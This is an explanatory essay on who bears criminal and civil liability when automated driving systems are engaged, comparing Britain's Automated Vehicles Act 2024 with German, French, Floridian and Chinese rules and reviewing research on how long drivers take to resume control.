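Several legislatures have passed laws under which a person who has switched on an approved system is not responsible for how the car drives while the system is on. An airline captain, by contrast, is responsible for the whole flight, even while the autopilot is flying. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is one of the most detailed of these laws. If the car that hit the stationary lorry on the motorway had been authorised under this Act, the person behind the wheel would have committed no driving offence, even if they had been looking out of the side window the whole time.

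### Which cars qualify

The immunity applies only in cars that the government has authorised, and a car must pass a "self-driving test" before it can be authorised. It must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs someone to watch the road therefore fails the test.

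The test requires a car to drive "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The government must publish principles for judging safety, and these must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. A car can pass for some places and conditions, such as motorways, and fail for others, such as city streets.

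Each authorisation specifies the feature, its permitted locations and circumstances, and one of two modes. In the "no-user-in-charge" mode, a licensed operator oversees the journey and everyone in the car is a passenger. In the "user-in-charge" mode, someone must be in a position to take control.

### The immunity and its exceptions

Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out the legal position of the user-in-charge. Under section 46, a person is the user-in-charge if the car has an authorised user-in-charge feature, the feature is engaged, and they are in the car and in a position to control it but are not controlling it. They stop being the user-in-charge if they take the wheel and steer.

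Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". The immunity covers speeding, careless driving and causing death by dangerous driving, as well as the use of the car's lights and signals. It does not cover the person's condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge can still commit an offence.

The immunity can continue after the automated driving ends. If the system enters a 30 mph zone at 50 mph and hands back control, the person is briefly speeding, although the system chose the speed. They remain immune for what results from the car's earlier behaviour, unless their own driving afterwards also contributes and falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. They should keep the immunity if they brake promptly, but would lose it if they carried on at 50 mph. The same rule helps the person if the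 system switches itself off one second before a collision. They are no longer the user-in-charge at impact, but the crash still results from what the car did while they were.

Section 48 lists the exceptions, and the main one applies when the system hands control back to the person. A transition demand is the system's request that the person take control within a set time, the transition period. The immunity ends when that period ends, even if the person has not touched the wheel. But the car must also deal safely with someone who fails to respond. If it doesn't, and the offence results from the car's failure, the person remains immune. Someone who ignores the demand could therefore be guilty of an offence if the car then stops where it should not, but not if the stop itself breached the safety requirements and caused the offence.

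The other exceptions are narrower. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking by someone who voluntarily leaves the car. It also does not protect a person who deliberately tampers with the equipment so that the system runs outside its authorised conditions, or who knows that somebody else has done so. If the system runs outside those conditions because of its own error, the person keeps the immunity.

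Even a user-in-charge who sees a lorry ahead and realises that the car is not braking commits no driving offence by doing nothing. If they grab the wheel, they become a driver, and a court can judge them by the usual standard of care. The Act therefore protects them slightly more if they do nothing than if they try to help. This probably has little effect on behaviour, since people in the car have their own lives to protect, but it shows how far Parliament went in removing the duty to supervise.

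### The duties that remain

Section 49 makes the user-in-charge the driver for every other law, so rules on insurance, children's seat belts and reporting accidents still apply to them. Under the section, they are responsible for what they do, as a driver would be, but a court may not attribute what the car does to them unless they caused it.

Some ordinary traffic rules fit this arrangement badly. For example, a ban on drivers holding a phone would probably still apply even though the person is free to ignore the road, because the ban covers the person's own conduct, not how the car drives. Section 50 allows ministers to change or clarify such rules by regulation.

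A driver who moves to the back seat keeps their duties as driver until somebody else takes over or the feature is disengaged. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless a licensed operator is overseeing the journey with an authorised no-user-in-charge feature. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

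Another new offence is using the system in a car whose condition makes this dangerous, if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the system was engaged. Badly worn tyres might be an example. The maximum sentence is again life imprisonment if someone dies. As in the older case of the lorry with failed brakes, the person can meet this duty by checking the vehicle before setting off.

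### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove every element of the offence, but under section 51 a defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had already expired. If they argue instead that the car failed to deal safely with an unanswered demand, they only need enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

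The lighter burden makes sense because a driver can hardly investigate the software. But the heavier burden also depends on electronic evidence. The best proof that the system was engaged is the car's own record, and the company that holds it may have an interest in the outcome. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring each authorisation to make it possible to tell which of several features was engaged at any moment, and by allowing regulations on collecting and sharing data. Without a reliable record, an innocent person could be convicted because they could not show that the system was driving.

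People also keep their protection if the government suspends or withdraws an authorisation and they could not reasonably have known about it.

### What the company takes on

Every authorised car must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the developer of the system. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be of good repute and financial standing. A public register records its identity, so a victim or police officer can find out which company is responsible.

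If an authorised car runs a red light, the user-in-charge is immune, and the company does not commit the driver's offence in their place. But the government can use the infraction as a ground to suspend, change or withdraw the authorisation, even if the company objects. The Act also allows compliance notices and monetary penalties. Giving false safety information or withholding safety information is a separate offence, with a more serious offence for cases involving death or serious injury, and senior managers can be personally liable.

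The Act therefore removes the driver's criminal liability and gives the manufacturer a regulatory duty, rather than simply transferring the liability. This has a practical advantage, because the same software may repeat a mistake in thousands of cars, and withdrawing an authorisation does more to prevent that than a fine for running one red light. But if someone is killed, there may be no trial comparable to one for dangerous driving unless there is evidence of concealment or of an offence under the general law, such as corporate manslaughter.

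### When the British rules will apply

Nobody can rely on the immunity yet. Part 2 was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, and the government may not authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. The principles were still a draft in September 2026, when ITS UK, an industry association, supported them in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Bringing the user-in-charge provisions into force early would have little effect, because there can be no user-in-charge without an authorised car. The government expects to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

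### Why the Law Commissions wanted a yes-or-no line

The Act largely follows a January 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform and had spent more than three years on automated vehicles. They recommended that the law distinguish clearly between features that assist a driver and features that drive, instead of grading legal duties by SAE level.

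The main concern was that people should know what the law expects of them. Before looking away from the road, a person needs to know whether the law allows it, yes or no. A duty to watch "somewhat less" at Level 3 than at Level 2 would be hard to follow and enforce. An SAE level also does not show that a system is safe, since a manufacturer can build a Level 3 car that drives badly.

Under the SAE's definition of Level 3, the person must respond to requests from the system and also to some evident vehicle failures, such as a broken suspension part, for which there may be no request. The Commissions thought that someone allowed to stop monitoring should only have to respond to a clear transition demand, and that a car that relies on them to notice anything else should not count as self-driving.

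The Commissions based this on evidence that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them to intervene. That evidence supports relieving the user-in-charge of the duty to monitor, but it also creates a problem for where the Commissions drew the line, because drivers below it must still do this monitoring and are fully responsible for it.

### Germany, France and Florida

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 without creating a new legal role. Under section 1a, a person who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even when they are not steering. The system must let the driver override it at any time and must warn them early enough when they need to take over.

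Section 1b allows this driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must take over when the system asks, or when they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist. A stationary lorry ahead may not be enough to trigger this duty, because a motorway system should be able to cope with one. The duty is clearer if the car accelerates towards the lorry after several minutes of erratic steering. The driver is allowed to look away but may later have to justify missing something, an uncertainty that the British rule avoids.

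German law gives the driver no general immunity from prosecution, though turning away from traffic as section 1b permits should not in itself count as negligence. It also deals better than the British immunity with a danger that the person has noticed and the system has not. A passenger in the back would probably expect the person in front to respond.

France has combined immunity for drivers with criminal liability for manufacturers. Its rules on "driving delegation" date from an ordinance of April 2021 and have applied since September 2022. Under article L123-1 of the Highway Code, drivers are not criminally responsible for offences that result from a manoeuvre made while an automated system has control under its conditions of use. They must remain in a state and position to respond to a takeover request. They become responsible again when they take control, or when the transition period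 ends and they have not done so.

Responsibility also returns to the person if they disobey police instructions or fail to give way to emergency vehicles with priority. This is a practical compromise for situations that are difficult for automated systems, but it brings back a small part of the monitoring duty. The person may look away from the road, but they may still have to notice a siren or an officer's signal before the system does.

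Article L123-2 makes the manufacturer, or its authorised representative, criminally liable for certain offences of involuntary death or injury while the system has control, if a court establishes fault. This comes closer than the British Act to treating the manufacturer as the driver. But proving fault in criminal law requires more than showing that the car caused the death, and the negligence cases against Airbus and Air France show how long it can take to decide whether a company was at fault.

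A 2012 Florida law made the person who engaged an autonomous system the car's legal operator, even if they were not in the car. In 2019, the legislature amended section 316.85 of the state's statutes so that the system itself "shall be deemed to be the operator" while engaged, whether or not a person is present. In a car that still needs a human operator, the system must alert that person if it fails, and must bring the car to a minimal-risk condition if they cannot take over.

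Under the 2019 rule, the person in the car is no longer the operator. The rule is less helpful to a police officer who wants to issue a ticket, because its deeming provision does not name a company that is responsible in the system's place. Britain addresses this problem by requiring an authorised self-driving entity.

### China's draft law

According to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026), China's draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while a car's autonomous function is active. The draft had its first reading in the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 25 August 2026. Cars with only driver assistance, and autonomous cars with the function switched off, would remain under the ordinary rules.

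The draft defines an autonomous car as one that continuously performs all driving tasks in place of the driver under its design operating conditions. It does not use level numbers, but the definition covers Level 3 cars, even though a person in such a car must still respond to a request to take over. The first Level 3 cars are already running on public roads in designated areas of China.

In China, a manufacturer that believes a violation had nothing to do with the autonomous function has to prove it, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on the party with better access to the data. In Britain, by contrast, the defendant has to prove that they were the user-in-charge. The Chinese rules also require the manufacturer to ensure that the function cannot be activated outside its operating conditions and to offer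 training to owners.

The relevant article of the draft concerns traffic violations, though some reports have made it sound broader. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026), for example, describes the manufacturer as responsible for accidents. A violation can occur without an accident, and the fact that an accident occurred does not determine who owes compensation or has committed a crime. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

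The draft also contains no rule for a system that disengages moments before a crash. An expert quoted by Yicai Global expects later regulations and courts to decide such cases. Zheng warned that manufacturers could deactivate a system, or tamper with it after an accident, to avoid liability, and that the rules on storing data need clarification. Britain's protection for what results from the car's earlier behaviour would deal with disengagement just before a crash. Germany has partly addressed data storage by requiring cars to record when control passes between the driver and the system.

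In February 2026, the industry ministry issued separate draft safety rules that would require a Level 3 car to reach a safe place and stop if the person ignored a takeover request, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). The requirement applies to the car, so it does not establish whether a person who ignores the request breaks the law.

The public could comment on the draft traffic law until 26 September 2026, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Caixin's *道交法修订草案新增专章规定 自动驾驶汽车正走进现实* (2026) reports that the draft also goes through several rounds of review and that more than half of the Standing Committee must approve it before it can become law. The provisions could still change.

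| Jurisdiction | Who answers for driving offences while the system is on | Duties the person keeps | What ends the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, not yet usable | The user-in-charge is immune; the authorised company faces regulatory sanctions | Be fit and licensed to drive, keep the car insured and safe, respond to a transition demand | Taking control or the end of the transition period; exceptions for tampering, tolls and parking |
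| Germany | The driver, if at fault | Stay alert enough to take over without delay | A request to take over, or obvious circumstances |
| France | The manufacturer, for certain offences of death or injury, if at fault | Stay able to respond, obey police and give way to emergency vehicles | Taking control, the end of the transition period, or ignoring police or priority vehicles |
| Florida | The system, as the deemed operator | Respond to an alert if the car needs a human operator | Disengaging the system |
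| China, draft | The manufacturer or importer, unless it proves the violation was unrelated to the system | Not to alter the function; the chapter lists no duty to stay alert | Switching the function off; responsibility during handover remains unclear |

### The Vienna Convention

These national choices have to fit international road traffic law. The Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Countries that have joined it, including Britain, Germany and France, therefore had to explain who drives an automated car. Germany answered in 2017 that the person who activates the system is still the driver and can always override it. The United States never joined the Convention, so Florida had more freedom to name the system as the operator.

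Under a new Article 34 bis, which came into force in July 2022, a car meets the driver requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. This removes an obstacle to national laws that do not require a human driver. The article does not make the system a person or assign responsibility for accidents, and it leaves each country to decide who is responsible in the driver's place.

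Its effect is also limited to the territory where those domestic rules apply. A driver who crosses the Rhine from Strasbourg to Kehl with the system engaged would need to know beforehand that they will lose the French immunity and come under the German duty to notice obvious circumstances, even if the car drives the same way on both sides.

### What happens just below the line

Because Britain draws a yes-or-no line, a person can learn before a journey whether they may stop watching the road. After a crash, police have to establish whether an authorised feature was engaged, but they don't have to estimate how much of the driving the person was doing. The public register identifies a responsible company. The Act also restricts certain marketing terms to authorised cars and prohibits communications likely to confuse people about what a vehicle can do.

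Responsibility depends on whether a car is authorised, even though an authorised car and one with driver assistance can drive almost equally well. If one of each hits a stationary lorry after an uneventful hour, and both systems make the same mistake, the person in the authorised car is immune from prosecution. The person in the other car may be prosecuted for careless driving and gets no partial immunity for the hour in which the system did all the steering and braking.

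There is good reason to treat the two drivers differently. The first had permission to look away, while the second knew, or should have known, that they had to watch the road, and could have braked if they had been watching. If the second driver was reading messages, the prosecution concerns their own choice as well as the machine's mistake. The argument is weaker if they were trying to watch but had become slow to react, because their duty was clear but their practical control was poor.

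A graded immunity would not necessarily solve this. Someone travelling at 110 km/h cannot adjust their attention to match a 60 per cent share of legal responsibility. A clear line works better as an instruction given beforehand. A court has time afterwards to consider the design of the system, the warnings and what the driver could actually do, and classifying someone as the driver need not settle how much blame they deserve.

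The manufacturer also has considerable influence over whether its customers keep the duties of driving. They keep them if the company sells driver assistance, whereas an authorised system brings the company continuing duties and the risk of sanctions. The company has some reason to seek authorisation, since it cannot advertise an unauthorised car as self-driving, but it may still be cheaper to improve driver assistance and leave the customer responsible for driving.

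Many drivers could be affected. Xinhua reports that Level 2 systems have a penetration rate of 70.5% among passenger vehicles in China in 2026, while Level 3 is only beginning in designated areas. *2027 will be the UK's year of the self-driving car* (McNamara, 2026) reports a prediction that Chinese manufacturers will flood the European market for "L2++" cars, whose advanced assistance stops just short of self-driving. People who buy these cars will still have all the duties of a driver, but they will do less of the driving than anyone else with those duties.

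## Taking back control on request

A person who stops watching the road in a Level 3 car still has one driving duty, which is to take over when the car issues a transition demand. In Britain and France, the person becomes responsible again when the transition period ends. The length of that period therefore determines how long their protection lasts and whether they have a realistic chance of taking over in time.

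The most detailed timing rules are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems do all the driving on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h. The January 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. The rules apply to the vehicle and its manufacturer, and the driver's duties are still set by national law.

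### From the demand to the safe stop

A handback begins when the system detects that it is reaching a limit. The manufacturer is responsible for this detection, since the person is allowed to look away. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before it if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the demand must come as soon as the system detects it, and the person gets no warning if the system fails to do so.

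The system must also check that somebody is available to take over. It issues a takeover demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two of these in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue the demand. Under these limits, nearly a minute could pass between a driver falling asleep and the car starting to stop.

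The demand combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. It must become more insistent within four seconds, and the car's screens immediately stop showing films or games. A person can still miss it, for example if they are deaf and looking at a book. In Britain, section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to set rules so that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, with particular regard to disabled people.

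The car must keep driving during the transition period, and under the British Act it is expected to do so safely and legally, so the person only has to get ready to take over. This arrangement is weakest when the system demands a takeover because part of it has broken. Regulation 157 allows for the possibility that a severe failure will leave the car unable to meet the normal requirements, and it permits the car to begin stopping immediately.

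If the person responds in time, the duty of driving returns to them. The regulation is meant to prevent accidental handovers. Pressing the brake switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. When the system has demanded that the driver take over, holding the wheel is enough, provided that the system confirms the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The car may not then switch to a driver-assistance mode that keeps steering, which could leave the person unsure who was driving.

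If the person doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre" under the regulation. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this, unless there is a severe failure. The car then switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally no harder than 4 m/s². At 110 km/h, it travels about 306 metres in the ten seconds and another 117 while braking at that limit, a total of over 420 metres unless it slows down beforehand. The manufacturer is responsible for making the stop as safe as the circumstances allow, but the car may still stop in a live traffic lane if it cannot reach the hard shoulder.

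### The British options

The ten seconds in Regulation 157 determine when the car may begin stopping, but they have become a de facto international benchmark for how long a driver should have to take back control, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). The British Act requires a period long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take control, as far as ministers consider this reasonably practicable, but does not specify a number of seconds.

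The Department's call for evidence ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. One option was a fixed minimum period like the one in Regulation 157, and the Department asked how long it should be. It also raised the possibility of procedures that vary by situation or user, and of standard signals across makes of car. A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems sets no minimum period and leaves each manufacturer to justify its choice in a safety case. The call for evidence created no binding rules, and the Act leaves the duration to secondary legislation and technical standards. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*, expected further consultations on the wider framework during 2026.

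A fixed time limit for taking back control is easy for drivers to learn and courts to apply. A limit set by the manufacturer could fit its system better, but a driver who changes cars might not know they have less time than before. The Department also wanted evidence on how well people resume control after doing something else, and asked whether users should have special training.

### How long people take

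Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by two degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, the mean ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer.

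The review also gives results from three experiments, by Körber and colleagues (2016), Li and colleagues (2018) and Yoon and colleagues (2019). The table shows some of these results.

| Experiment | Drivers | Activity before the request | Traffic | Mean takeover time (standard deviation), seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Körber and colleagues | Young | None | Light | 2.58 (0.97) |
| Körber and colleagues | Young | Phone conversation | Light | 2.76 (0.88) |
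| Körber and colleagues | Young | None | Heavy | 3.52 (1.17) |
| Körber and colleagues | Young | Phone conversation | Heavy | 3.66 (1.24) |
| Yoon and colleagues | All ages | Watching a video | Light | 1.97 (0.95) |
| Li and colleagues | Young | Reading | Light | 3.61 (1.79) |
| Li and colleagues | Old | Reading | Light | 4.33 (1.84) |

For Körber's young drivers, a phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds, while heavy traffic added about 0.9. A conversation leaves the eyes free, so this says little about someone looking at a screen. The readers took longer, but their situation was also less urgent, so reading may not explain the whole difference. (The video watchers had a combined visual and sound warning in an urgent situation, which may be why they were so quick.)

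A person can make a first input before they are driving well again. To study what happens after that input, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving*, put 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. The request came seven seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it. Each driver did this nine times, at three traffic densities and with three levels of a memory task that involved tracking a moving blue box.

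All the drivers avoided the crash, but in denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. The harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision, but had no significant effect on braking or steering. Drivers did best when five or six seconds remained after their first input, with almost no difference between the two.

They also reported how much time they would have liked in total. Liang and colleagues summarise the answers in a formula, in which the time is in seconds:

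preferred total time = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

A driver who takes three seconds to react would prefer 8.7 seconds in total to take back control, and one who takes 4.5 seconds would prefer ten. These are preferences for a comfortable takeover, not the minimum for a safe one. But the participants had practised, and each request came within a minute of the automation starting, so a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour could well be slower.

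The times in this experiment are not directly comparable with those in Regulation 157, because the simulated car would have hit the obstacle after seven seconds, whereas an approved car must keep driving safely for the whole transition phase.

Researchers are still testing how much warning to give drivers. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a simulator study with four secondary-task conditions and warnings of 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before a work zone. It cites earlier evidence that takeover time increases by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each extra second of warning. On that estimate, a driver who gets ten seconds of warning instead of five takes over 1 to 1.5 seconds later, so they have 3.5 to 4 more seconds to understand the situation and act.

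### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

A legal deadline applies to each driver, so if the transition period equalled the average takeover time, a large share of drivers would miss it even if they responded as fast as they could. The law would then hold them responsible for a task they had no practical control over.

Takeover times also have a long tail. Most people respond within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, and studies with similar means can differ greatly in how many slow drivers they include. Eriksson and Stanton are among the researchers who found this pattern. In their 2017 experiment, 26 people took over at a simulated 70 mph when there was no emergency (Claims Journal, 2017). The 19.79 seconds in the meta-analysis is one study's mean, so at least one driver in that study must have taken at least that long.

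If the times of the older readers in Li's experiment followed a symmetrical bell curve, with a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84, about 1,000 responses in a million would take more than ten seconds. With the same mean and standard deviation but a long tail (a log-normal distribution), about 12,000 would. If drivers then needed another five seconds to drive well again, more than a quarter would not be ready within ten seconds. These figures are only an illustration, since the real shape of the tail depends on the drivers and the situation.

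Some of the drivers slowest to respond will be tired, old or disabled, and many of them may legally use the system. Britain requires that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand to take back control, but this would achieve little if they did not have enough time to act on it.

But a longer period also has drawbacks. Liang and colleagues warn in their review that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin, which their experiment puts at 5.3 to 6.35 seconds. This could work well technically, but it would be an awkward legal deadline because drivers could not know in advance how long they had. It may be better to keep a generous fixed deadline and let the car adapt within it. The car's ability to stop safely also matters, because it makes most late responses only an inconvenience.

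### Widen and Koopman's safe harbour

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, have drafted rules for American states that set when responsibility returns to the human driver. The rules rely on a legal fiction, the "computer driver". *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) defines this as a computer with sustained control of the steering. The computer driver would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be responsible for any breach. Koopman complained to Congress that one company was telling customers they could play video games at the wheel but would not commit to being responsible if the car crashed while they were playing.

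Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, divide driving into four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Transition rules determine who is mainly responsible for avoiding harm when the mode changes. They also limit when a court may find the human contributorily negligent (careless in a way that helped cause the harm). Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, turn these rules into a proposed statute. For part of the takeover period, the statute would bar any finding of contributory negligence or comparative fault against the human, so a jury could not assign them a share of the blame.

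In AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, Koopman gave the length of this protected time as ten seconds, after which the duty of care passes to the human. The ten seconds apply when the computer requests a takeover and when the driver ignores warnings from the monitoring system. The rule is meant to stop manufacturers from blaming a driver who has only just looked up, without protecting one who ignores the car indefinitely.

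Ten seconds may not always be enough for a reasonable driver to take control. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, 2023), Widen and Koopman themselves raise the case of a car that is already in an unrecoverable position when it requests a takeover.

### One demand, second by second

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h while its user reads on the built-in screen. The lane markings disappear at roadworks, and the car issues a proper demand with a ten-second transition period. The table shows who would be liable for a collision at different times. The British column covers criminal liability for the driving and the other covers civil negligence, so both could apply to the same crash.

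| What happens | British Act | Widen and Koopman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The person has not taken over, and the car crashes at second 7 | The person is immune; the authorised company may face regulatory action | The manufacturer, if the computer drove negligently; the person has no share of the fault |
| The person has not taken over, and the car crashes at second 12 | The person may be prosecuted, unless the crash results from the car failing to deal safely with the unanswered demand | The person has owed the duty of care since second 10 |
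| The person takes the wheel at second 6 and crashes at second 8 | The person is immune if the car's earlier behaviour led to the crash and their own careless driving did not contribute | Probably the manufacturer, if the ten seconds continue after the person takes the wheel |

At second 7, a German court could reach a different result. German law requires the driver to take over without delay when the system requests it, so the court could ask whether an alert driver would have responded sooner. Seven seconds is slow compared with the response times in most experiments. French law would still protect the driver from criminal liability because the transition period has not ended.

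At second 12, the car should be two seconds into its safe stop. If it has been braking at 4 m/s², it is still travelling at about 80 km/h. If it has instead swerved into another vehicle, the user-in-charge may keep their immunity. Losing immunity would not in itself make them guilty, because a court still cannot attribute the car's behaviour to them unless they caused it. So the prosecution would probably have to rely on their failure to take over. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, an injured person could sue the human for negligence, and could still sue the manufacturer for product liability if the car was defective.

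The crash at second 8 falls under section 47(3) of the British Act, in the part headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024). Suppose the car was drifting towards a barrier when the person grabbed the wheel. They are now the driver, but they remain immune if the crash results from the drift and they did what a careful and competent driver would have done in the circumstances. If they panicked and swerved into the next lane, they could be prosecuted. This test is demanding for someone who looked up from a screen two seconds earlier, although a court can take that into account as part of the circumstances. Liang and colleagues suspect that drivers in their experiment who took over within three seconds often acted hastily or overreacted.

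Widen and Koopman's proposal would give this driver more protection if the ten seconds continue to run after the driver takes the wheel. Koopman describes them as time "for the human to regain control", which could also mean that they end at that point. The first reading fits the purpose better, because under the second a driver who responded quickly would lose protection that a slower driver kept.

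The British Act may create this problem too. Suppose the person takes the wheel at second 9, as the demand requires, and crashes at second 11 because of the position the car had left them in. Section 48(1) removes the immunity for any act after the transition period ends. Read literally, this includes the immunity in section 47(3), even though the person took over on time. The exception for a car that deals badly with an unanswered demand would not apply, because the person did answer it. They could still defend themselves against a charge of careless driving by showing that they drove carefully, but that would not help with a speeding charge if the car had handed back control above the speed limit. A court might read the section more narrowly to avoid this result, and ministers could prevent many such cases by requiring the car to be in a safe position before the period ends.

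A second or two can decide the case, so the evidence has to be equally precise. Slaughter and May report that the government is considering a requirement to keep key data, including timestamps, for up to 39 months to support claims.

### An obvious danger without a demand

The stationary lorry from the first example is a harder case, because the car issues no demand for the driver to take over. Without relying on the driver, Regulation 157 requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. But if the system does not detect the lorry, it will neither brake nor warn anyone.

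*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment on such "silent" failures. In one drive, participants had to read words on signs above the road. In the other, they also had to do a visual task on a screen near the gear lever. When the automation failed without warning, participants with the screen task took longer to regain control and left their lane more often. Their eyes also moved more erratically, presumably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for an explanation.

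Even a person who is looking at the road has little time. The lorry is visible from 150 metres, and the car is travelling at 110 km/h. If the person starts braking after 2.72 seconds, the average in the meta-analysis, and the car slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops about eight metres short of the lorry. If they start one second later, the car hits the lorry at about 68 km/h.

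In either case, a British user-in-charge who does nothing remains immune, while a German driver may be at fault for missing an obvious danger. In the United States, Widen and Koopman's JURIST article warns that a court could hold a Level 3 operator criminally liable for a failure that occurred while the system was engaged, regardless of any assurance in the owner's manual.

Their own proposal includes a duty to intervene when a person would reasonably know to do so. Koopman's summary of the papers, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), presents this as a rule for shared responsibility, where the human supervises the computer. The rule suits a supervising driver better than one who is allowed to read. If a state extended it to Level 3, a driver who was reading should not be at fault for missing the lorry, because they had no reason to look up.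 A driver who watched the car approach the lorry for five seconds without touching the brake would have a weaker excuse.

A duty limited to dangers the person actually noticed would be fairer than one based on what they should have noticed. A breach would be hard to prove, though the cameras that monitor a driver's attention might provide some evidence. The duty would also put a person who glances up at greater legal risk than one who keeps reading. Britain avoids this by imposing no duty at all.

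## Supervising a system that does the work

Driver assistance (Level 2) gives drivers no transition period, because they are legally driving the whole time and must watch the road. *From semi to fully autonomous vehicles* (Bellet, Cunneen and colleagues, 2019) explains that drivers kept this duty when the Vienna Convention was amended in 2016 to allow assistance systems. They must monitor even a system that can take control of the car, and they are fully responsible for a crash unless the vehicle or its software has evidently failed.

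### What the driver has to do

The international approval standard for these systems, *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), came into force on 22 September 2024. In the introduction, UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules, states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor both the surroundings and the system.

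Manufacturers put the same duty in their instructions. Ford tells owners in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Tesla warned the first users of its Full Self-Driving Beta that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

The driver's duty to supervise is continuous, but the car enforces it only at intervals. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes this enforcement in Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes.

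| Time since the driver looked away | What the car does | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | Nothing | Up to 153 metres |
| 5 seconds | Shows a warning, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument display | 153 metres |
| 8 seconds | Adds the chime if the driver is still looking at the instrument display | 244 metres |
| Later | Sounds a continuous alert, adds one the driver can feel, then brakes to 10 km/h or a stop | Varies |

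The stationary lorry in the first example was visible from 150 metres. A driver who looked away just as it came into view would get the first warning at about the moment of impact, so a driver who relies on the warnings is not doing what the law requires.

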